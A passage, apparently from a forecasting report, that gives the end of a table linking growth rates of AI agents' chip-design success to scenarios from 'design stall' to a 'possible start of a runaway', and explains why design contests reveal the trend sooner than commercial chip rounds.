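| Close to 1 | Agents lose most contests, and new processes lack designs despite strong demand | Design stall |
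| 1.7 to 2.1 | People still supply most new architectures | Steady progress |
| Well above 2.1 and accelerating | Agents win most contests, and engineer-hours fall in all parts of the work | Possible start of a runaway |

The contests matter because commercial chips arrive too slowly to show a trend. Three years is enough for only one full round for a chip like Jalapeño, and a large gain in one round could come from a single good idea. To confirm a runaway, the next round would have to bring a larger gain, or the same gain in less time.
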